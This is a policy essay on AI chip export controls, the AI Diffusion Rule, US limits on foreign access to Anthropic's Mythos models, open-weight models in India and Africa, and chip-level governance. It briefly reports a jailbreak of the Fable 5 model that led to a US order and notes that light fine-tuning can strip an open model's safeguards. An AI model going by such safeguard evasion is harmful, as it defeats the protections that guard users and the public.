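Training a model with 10²⁶ operations, the AI Diffusion Rule's threshold for closed models, would take about 29,000 H100s running for 100 days. This assumes each chip runs at 40 percent of its 16-bit speed, or about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. If efficiency improves fivefold each year, training an equally capable model would take 5,800 H100s a year later and about 1,200 after two years, which is below the rule's small-order exemption of 1,700 a year. Efficiency may not improve equally for every capability, but a fixed threshold clearly does not stay effective for long.

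Regulators could keep lowering the threshold, but it would soon catch universities and small companies, which Sastry and colleagues wanted to leave alone. More realistically, chip limits can delay attackers' access to powerful models. How much that delay helps a poorer country depends on what its defenders can do in the meantime. If a bank in Mumbai can use the best models to find and fix its weaknesses before criminals get similar models, a two-year delay helps it a lot. Without those models, the bank mostly faces the same attack later. Access for defenders is therefore part of the safety case as well as a form of compensation.

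### The nuclear comparison

Supporters of chip controls often compare chips with uranium, and people have long argued over whether nuclear controls are fair. In his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, President Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers share civilian technology through an international agency. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 made sharing this technology part of a bargain. It recognised as nuclear powers the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967. All other members promised never to acquire one. In return, they kept a right to civilian nuclear technology, and the five promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

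India refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, objecting that it barred countries without the bomb from acquiring it but let five others keep theirs, with no deadline for giving them up. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, also showed the risk of sharing civilian technology, because the plutonium came from a research reactor supplied by Canada, with heavy water from the United States. The main nuclear exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to tighten controls. In 2008, at Washington's urging, the group allowed civilian nuclear trade with India, which had still not signed the treaty.

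The history of nuclear non-proliferation supports both sides of the debate over chip controls. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than many people feared in the 1960s. But the five nuclear powers recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty never disarmed, and India won its exemption from nuclear trade rules partly because Washington considered it too important to exclude. Countries like Kenya and Peru have little of that leverage. The AI Diffusion Rule offered the countries it restricted less than the treaty did. US officials wrote it without those countries' agreement, and it didn't commit any top-tier country to limit its own AI.

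Chips are easier to withhold than uranium, because many countries can mine uranium but very few companies can make advanced chips. Other differences make chip controls weaker. Physics sets a minimum amount of fissile material for a bomb, while the compute needed for a given AI capability keeps falling. Inspectors can distinguish ordinary reactor fuel, usually enriched to less than 5 percent, from weapons-grade uranium at around 90 percent, but an H100 training a hacking model looks just like one training a model to spot crop disease. Thieves can also copy a model's weights, which they can't do with a bomb.

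For poorer countries, the biggest difference between nuclear and AI non-proliferation is what they give up. A country can renounce nuclear weapons and still have nuclear electricity. But an AI model that finds weaknesses in software helps both attackers and defenders, so a country that forgoes the dangerous capability also lacks a means of protection.

### Who got access to Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which let selected organisations use its Mythos Preview model to find flaws in important software. The founding partners listed in Prokerala's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026) were all American, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase. Constantin's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (2026) puts the eventual number of organisations at roughly 200, including the US government. A few Indian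 organisations also gained access, according to Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model*, which does not name them.

In June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for any foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States". The Business Times' *Anthropic pulls its most advanced AI models, including Mythos* (2026) reports that Anthropic withdrew them. The company believed the government had acted after discovering a way to "jailbreak" Fable 5 (trick it into ignoring its safeguards). Americans can use a jailbreak as easily as foreigners can, so nationality was a poor guide to the risk.

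Some early users, including the American companies Cisco and Dragos, kept access to Mythos Preview. Constantin reports that the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost its access. Two weeks after the order, Washington let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners", according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026). *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 returns as US clears access* (2026) describes these partners as more than 100 American companies and institutions.

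India's government was still negotiating. Its central bank had told banks to assess the threat from Mythos by the end of June (Kawale and Panda, 2026, *Assess Mythos Threat By June 30*). In early July the IT secretary, S. Krishnan, said existing models could handle 60 to 70 percent of the security testing India wanted. Ten days later, *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026) called US export restrictions a key hurdle and gave the same figure as the share of Mythos's capabilities that substitute models offered. That is a different and more doubtful claim, because the tests existing models couldn't do may have been the most important.

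CERT-In got access to Claude Mythos in early November, nearly five months after the US order. Officials quoted in Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos* planned to start slowly, because "the cure should not be worse than the problem". According to Kumar's *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development*, the government had by then also begun planning domestically controlled AI infrastructure to soften the effect of any future cut-off.

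In June the divide was between the United States and every other country, and a European agency was shut out along with Indian ones. But some countries are better able than others to negotiate their way back in. India has a huge market and a security partnership with Washington. *What AI Agent Attacks Mean for India's Cyberspace* (Goswamy, 2026) calls the two governments' response to the Indian break-ins an early test of whether they can manage frontier AI risk together. Few poorer countries can expect that much attention from Washington.

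### Ways to repay the cost

If chip limits make the whole world safer, a country that forgoes chips gives something up while everyone else benefits without doing so. That is a good reason for the others to share the burden. Cullen O'Keefe, one of Sastry's co-authors, proposed such an arrangement in 2024 under the name "Chips for Peace". Unlike the AI Diffusion Rule, it would place obligations on the countries leading in AI. The United States and its allies would regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits with other countries, and keep unsafe developers elsewhere from getting the chips they need.

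Shared compute is the most direct compensation for the restrictions. Sastry and colleagues list redistributing AI development between countries and a joint international project as possible uses of compute governance. A locally controlled data centre in the recipient country would narrow the gap in hosting. Free access to chips in Virginia would help researchers train models just as much, but the supplier could withdraw it. Neither would produce many models without engineers who know how to train them, as India's experience with subsidised chips suggests.

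Guaranteed access to models would cost rich countries less and help more people, since far more people use AI than build it. It would also directly address the defenders' problem. But a guarantee is only useful if it holds during a security scare, and the June order took effect with no notice period for foreign users. A credible promise would need at least a protected channel for agencies such as CERT-In and ENISA, which need the models most when a new danger appears. Even then, the benefits would reach many people slowly. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) reports that only 27 percent of people in low-income countries have internet access.

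Okolo and Raji put more weight on giving countries a voice in decisions. They complain that influential frameworks such as the EU's AI Act and the OECD's AI principles are spreading without involving most of the countries expected to follow them. A voice wouldn't give these countries more chips, but it could affect where the thresholds are set, who counts as a risk and how quickly a country can get a restriction lifted.

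How much a role in governing compute would affect poorer countries depends on the powers that come with it. Sastry and colleagues discuss multiparty control, under which a risky training run can go ahead only if several parties agree. A group of poorer countries could be one of those parties. That would give them power over the systems that endanger them, including the power to stop an American company's training run, so the US government would probably prefer to offer almost any other concession.

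## Whether open-weight models make up for scarce chips

A country short of chips can still use a model that someone else trained. If the model is open-weight, users need nobody's permission and can train it further on local languages or laws. An article in Just Security, an American law and policy journal, predicts that most governments, universities and start-ups will build on open models, because they will never have the resources to build frontier models from scratch.

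A downloaded copy of an open-weight model also keeps working if its supplier withdraws. Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that a US government order in June against foreign use of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 cut off American customers too, because Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time. A company running an open-weight model on its own servers would not have lost access.

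Open-weight models mainly narrow the gap in using AI. They also narrow part of the gap in building it, because adapting a finished model takes far less compute than training one. But a country still needs chips to run the models, so the gap in hosting remains. The gap in training frontier models remains too. The AI Diffusion Rule would not have restricted access to these models, since it exempted open weights.

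### The chips a downloaded model needs

To run at a useful speed, a large model generally has to fit in the memory of the chips running it. The memory needed for the weights is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes that store each one. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot first released in July 2025, has about a trillion parameters. At 4 bits, or half a byte, per parameter, the weights take up

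1,000,000,000,000 × 0.5 bytes = 500 gigabytes.

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the model takes at least seven. Processing text takes more memory, so an operator would probably use a standard eight-chip server. The Diffusion Rule's licence-free allowance of about 1,700 H100s a year would have filled 212 such servers, so a university or ministry could have run a leading open model without coming near the caps.

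Serving a whole population takes far more chips, because each server can produce only so much text at once. Suppose ten million people each ask for 2,000 tokens (word fragments) a day, peak demand is three times the average, and one server produces 3,000 tokens a second. Peak demand is then about 694,000 tokens a second, which takes about 230 servers, or 1,850 chips at eight per server. These inputs are illustrative. AI agents that work for hours on a single task would push the total much higher.

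Training a rival model is harder still. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each token of training text. Kimi K2 uses only 32 billion of its parameters for any one token, and Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, so the main training run took roughly

6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second each, seven H100s would take 34 years to complete a training run of about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. A full year's allowance of 1,700 H100s would take about 50 days, though a developer also needs chips for preliminary experiments. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take the same 1,700 chips more than four and a half years.

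Many local uses need much less than Kimi K2. In *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, points out that organisations without AI chips can run smaller open models on ordinary servers. Gomes also cites a Stanford estimate that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. That makes AI much cheaper to use, but it does little to help a country train its own models.

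### Who uses open models, and for what

Developers have taken up Chinese open models quickly. *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (Munga, 2026) reports that developers have published more than 150,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, compared with 83,000 derived from Google's models. The New York Times analysed eight million users of OpenRouter, a service that offers more than 400 models, and found that Chinese open models accounted for about half of the use, up from less than a quarter a year earlier. That result is reported in a Chinese state newspaper article, *中国AI模型在非洲市场获青睐* ("Chinese AI models find favour in the African market") (Zhang, 2026). Both sites serve customers worldwide, including in Silicon Valley, so neither figure measures adoption in poorer countries.

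The evidence from Africa consists mostly of individual cases. In Uganda, a system called Sunflower gives farmers weather forecasts and crop advice in more than 30 local languages. Its developers tested models from Meta and Google but chose Qwen because it understood Ugandan languages better, according to allAfrica's *Les modèles chinois bousculent les géants américains de l'IA sur le continent* (2026).

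The Kenyan entrepreneur Sentai Simons used about a million legal files to adapt a Chinese model into JibuDocs, which turns paper legal records into searchable databases. Simons spent roughly $25,000 and estimates that a commercial service such as Claude would have cost more than $1 million, according to Xinhua's *Chinese open-source AI helps African innovators cut costs, develop local solutions* (2026). Xinhua is China's state news agency and the comparison is Simons's own, so the exact ratio may be unreliable. The finished system takes up about 140 gigabytes, which would fit in the memory of two H100s.

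Curacel, a Nigerian insurance platform, uses the Chinese model GLM for coding, sorting data and some customer requests, but uses Western models for complex or sensitive work. allAfrica describes this mix as typical, with companies choosing Chinese models for low-cost, repetitive tasks and American ones where accuracy or reasoning matters most. Open weights have therefore made routine AI affordable for these companies, but have not replaced the most capable closed models.

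### National models

Governments have made different choices from start-ups. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (Chavez, 2026) draws on an index of 139 government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China, 50 of which are language models. Developers have disclosed how they built 40 of the 50. They built 17 from scratch, adapted an open-weight model for 19, and did both for four.

The 23 projects that adapted an existing model list 36 base models between them. Meta's Llama accounts for 14 of these and Qwen for only five. Indonesia's Sahabat-AI and Chile's Latam-GPT both use Llama. But Qwen was gaining when the counts stopped in January 2026. Only one project had used it before 2025, and one more adopted it in each quarter of that year, two in Thailand, one in Uganda and one in the United Arab Emirates. Many of the governments in the index are rich, so the index is at best a rough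 guide to the Global South.

India has mostly tried to train its own models. BharatGen, a government-backed project, builds models from scratch and publishes their weights. Sarvam AI, a start-up that the government chose to develop a national model, first adapted an open model from the French company Mistral. In February 2026, Sarvam released two models that it had trained from scratch. The larger has 105 billion parameters, about a tenth as many as Kimi K2.

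Rhodium Group thinks Chinese models are attractive for India's national AI effort because the country's own attempts at frontier models have gone badly. Since Indian users have left subsidised chips idle, a finished model may be more useful to them than more hardware. Using Chinese models would be politically awkward, because the Indian government has repeatedly used security powers against Chinese technology companies. Still, a downloaded model carries less risk than a Chinese app, because an Indian operator can run it without sending data to China.

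### Independence or a change of supplier

Zhang reports that some African developers compare using an American model to renting a house and using a Chinese one to owning a home. The comparison holds for a copy already on their servers, because neither Alibaba nor Beijing can take it back. But models improve so fast that a copy soon falls behind, and no company has to release its next model. Chavez sees signs that Alibaba is becoming more closed. Meta has said that its Muse Spark model is unsuitable for open release in its current form, which leaves the national projects built on Llama without an obvious model to move to.

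The Chinese government could also restrict what its companies publish. President Xi Jinping called for openness in AI in July 2026, but he also stressed security and control in the same speech, as Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* In October the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology. It excludes access over the internet and technology that is already public, and it would simplify licensing for open-source exports.

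Beijing does not seem to be stopping open releases for now. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). But the draft export controls would restrict running a Chinese model on foreign servers more than renting access to it, and users get their independence from running it locally. The draft would also restrict tools for finding software vulnerabilities, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Cyber defenders in poorer countries, who have struggled to get access to Mythos, could find Chinese alternatives restricted too.

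The US government may also restrict the use of Chinese models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that sanctions over them are "on the table", according to Lawfare. Depending on how the government wrote the sanctions, a Kenyan company running Qwen on rented American servers could lose access to the servers, even though it would still have the model.

Dependence on American hardware would continue in any case. Joshi (2026) reports in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* that Nvidia supplied chips for 52 percent of the infrastructure projects in the index that Chavez uses. Joshi also describes a supercomputer that the Emirati company G42 agreed in February 2026 to deploy in India. The Emirates will pay for it and Indian law will govern its data, but its chips will be American.

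Relying on Chinese developers for future versions still means depending on a supplier, only a different one. This dependence is looser than a subscription because a developer can keep using the old copy while looking for another model. Sunflower's developers have already switched to Google's open-weight Gemma for newer work. Munga attributes the switch to practical advantages, since Gemma's smaller models need less compute, fit on phones and handle speech. allAfrica says they switched because Sunflower had produced answers favourable to Beijing and avoided sensitive questions. The developers did not need anyone's permission to switch, but they did need a good alternative, so poorer countries benefit if American companies keep publishing weights too.

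### The safety objection

The main objection to open release is that users can remove a model's safeguards and the developer cannot recall the model afterwards. Gomes accepts that a small amount of further training can strip the safeguards within minutes, but points out that closed models have a similar weakness wherever their developers let customers retrain them. However, the company running a closed model can look for misuse, close an account or withdraw the model, which a developer cannot do once it has published the weights. Misuse can also harm the countries that benefit from open models, as CERT-In's report of criminals using free AI hacking tools suggests.

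Few prominent companies support a general ban on open-weight models. After some US officials suggested restricting Chinese open models, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter against broad restrictions. Nvidia has a commercial interest because customers who run their own models need chips, but the letter concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". Anthropic, which keeps its own models closed, also opposes blanket bans, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). In December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, 2026).

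The US government's position is less clear. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had not published its framework for licensing AI models, and outsiders did not know which models the framework covered.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a middle course in which developers release a model openly only as far as its tested risks allow. People who use models for crop advice or legal archives would probably lose little. Those who defend software against attacks would lose more, because a model that is very good at finding software weaknesses is among the most likely to stay closed.

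### Governing the hardware instead

Gomes argues that restricting open models would move the danger to places that are harder to monitor, as users turned to unofficial copies, foreign cloud services and suppliers outside Western rules. The evidence for this is indirect. It includes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69 percent of organisations suspected or knew that staff were using banned AI tools. Both show that people evade restrictions, but not how many would do so if developers stopped publishing weights.

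Gomes would keep weights open and govern the chips that run them, using tamper-resistant components that can prove how someone has used a chip. The proposal starts with three rules:

- Chips would keep a signed record of training runs above a set amount of compute.
- The most capable models would run only on approved installations, so that nobody could make unauthorised copies.
- Chips would check in periodically with an oversight authority, and a chip that missed its check-in would lose some of its capability.

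The first rule has the same weakness that Gomes identifies in the EU's AI Act. Removing safeguards takes so little compute that it falls below any threshold for large training runs. Gomes adds other protections, such as safety tests before release and legal liability for companies, but product liability is unlikely to deter criminals. Existing chips would also stay outside the system for years, and small models can run on ordinary computers.

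The other two rules do make access depend on chips again. If a model runs only on approved installations, people need permission to run it even if its weights are public. The check-ins would let someone slow down a country's servers, so a foreign authority could disable a downloaded model much as Washington's order disabled Fable 5. Gomes admits that governing hardware "repositions" the concentration of the chip supply chain without ending it.

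How much independence poorer countries would lose depends on who controls the approvals. Gomes proposes that several parties would have to agree before anyone could restrict a chip, and that regional bodies such as the African Union and Mercosur would carry out the checks. Without those protections, the system would take away much of the independence that makes open weights attractive. Even with them, a country could have less freedom in how it used its chips. That might be a reasonable trade for a country that cannot buy enough chips today, because Gomes also wants export rules relaxed for manufacturers that build in certified safety features, which could make more chips available to it.
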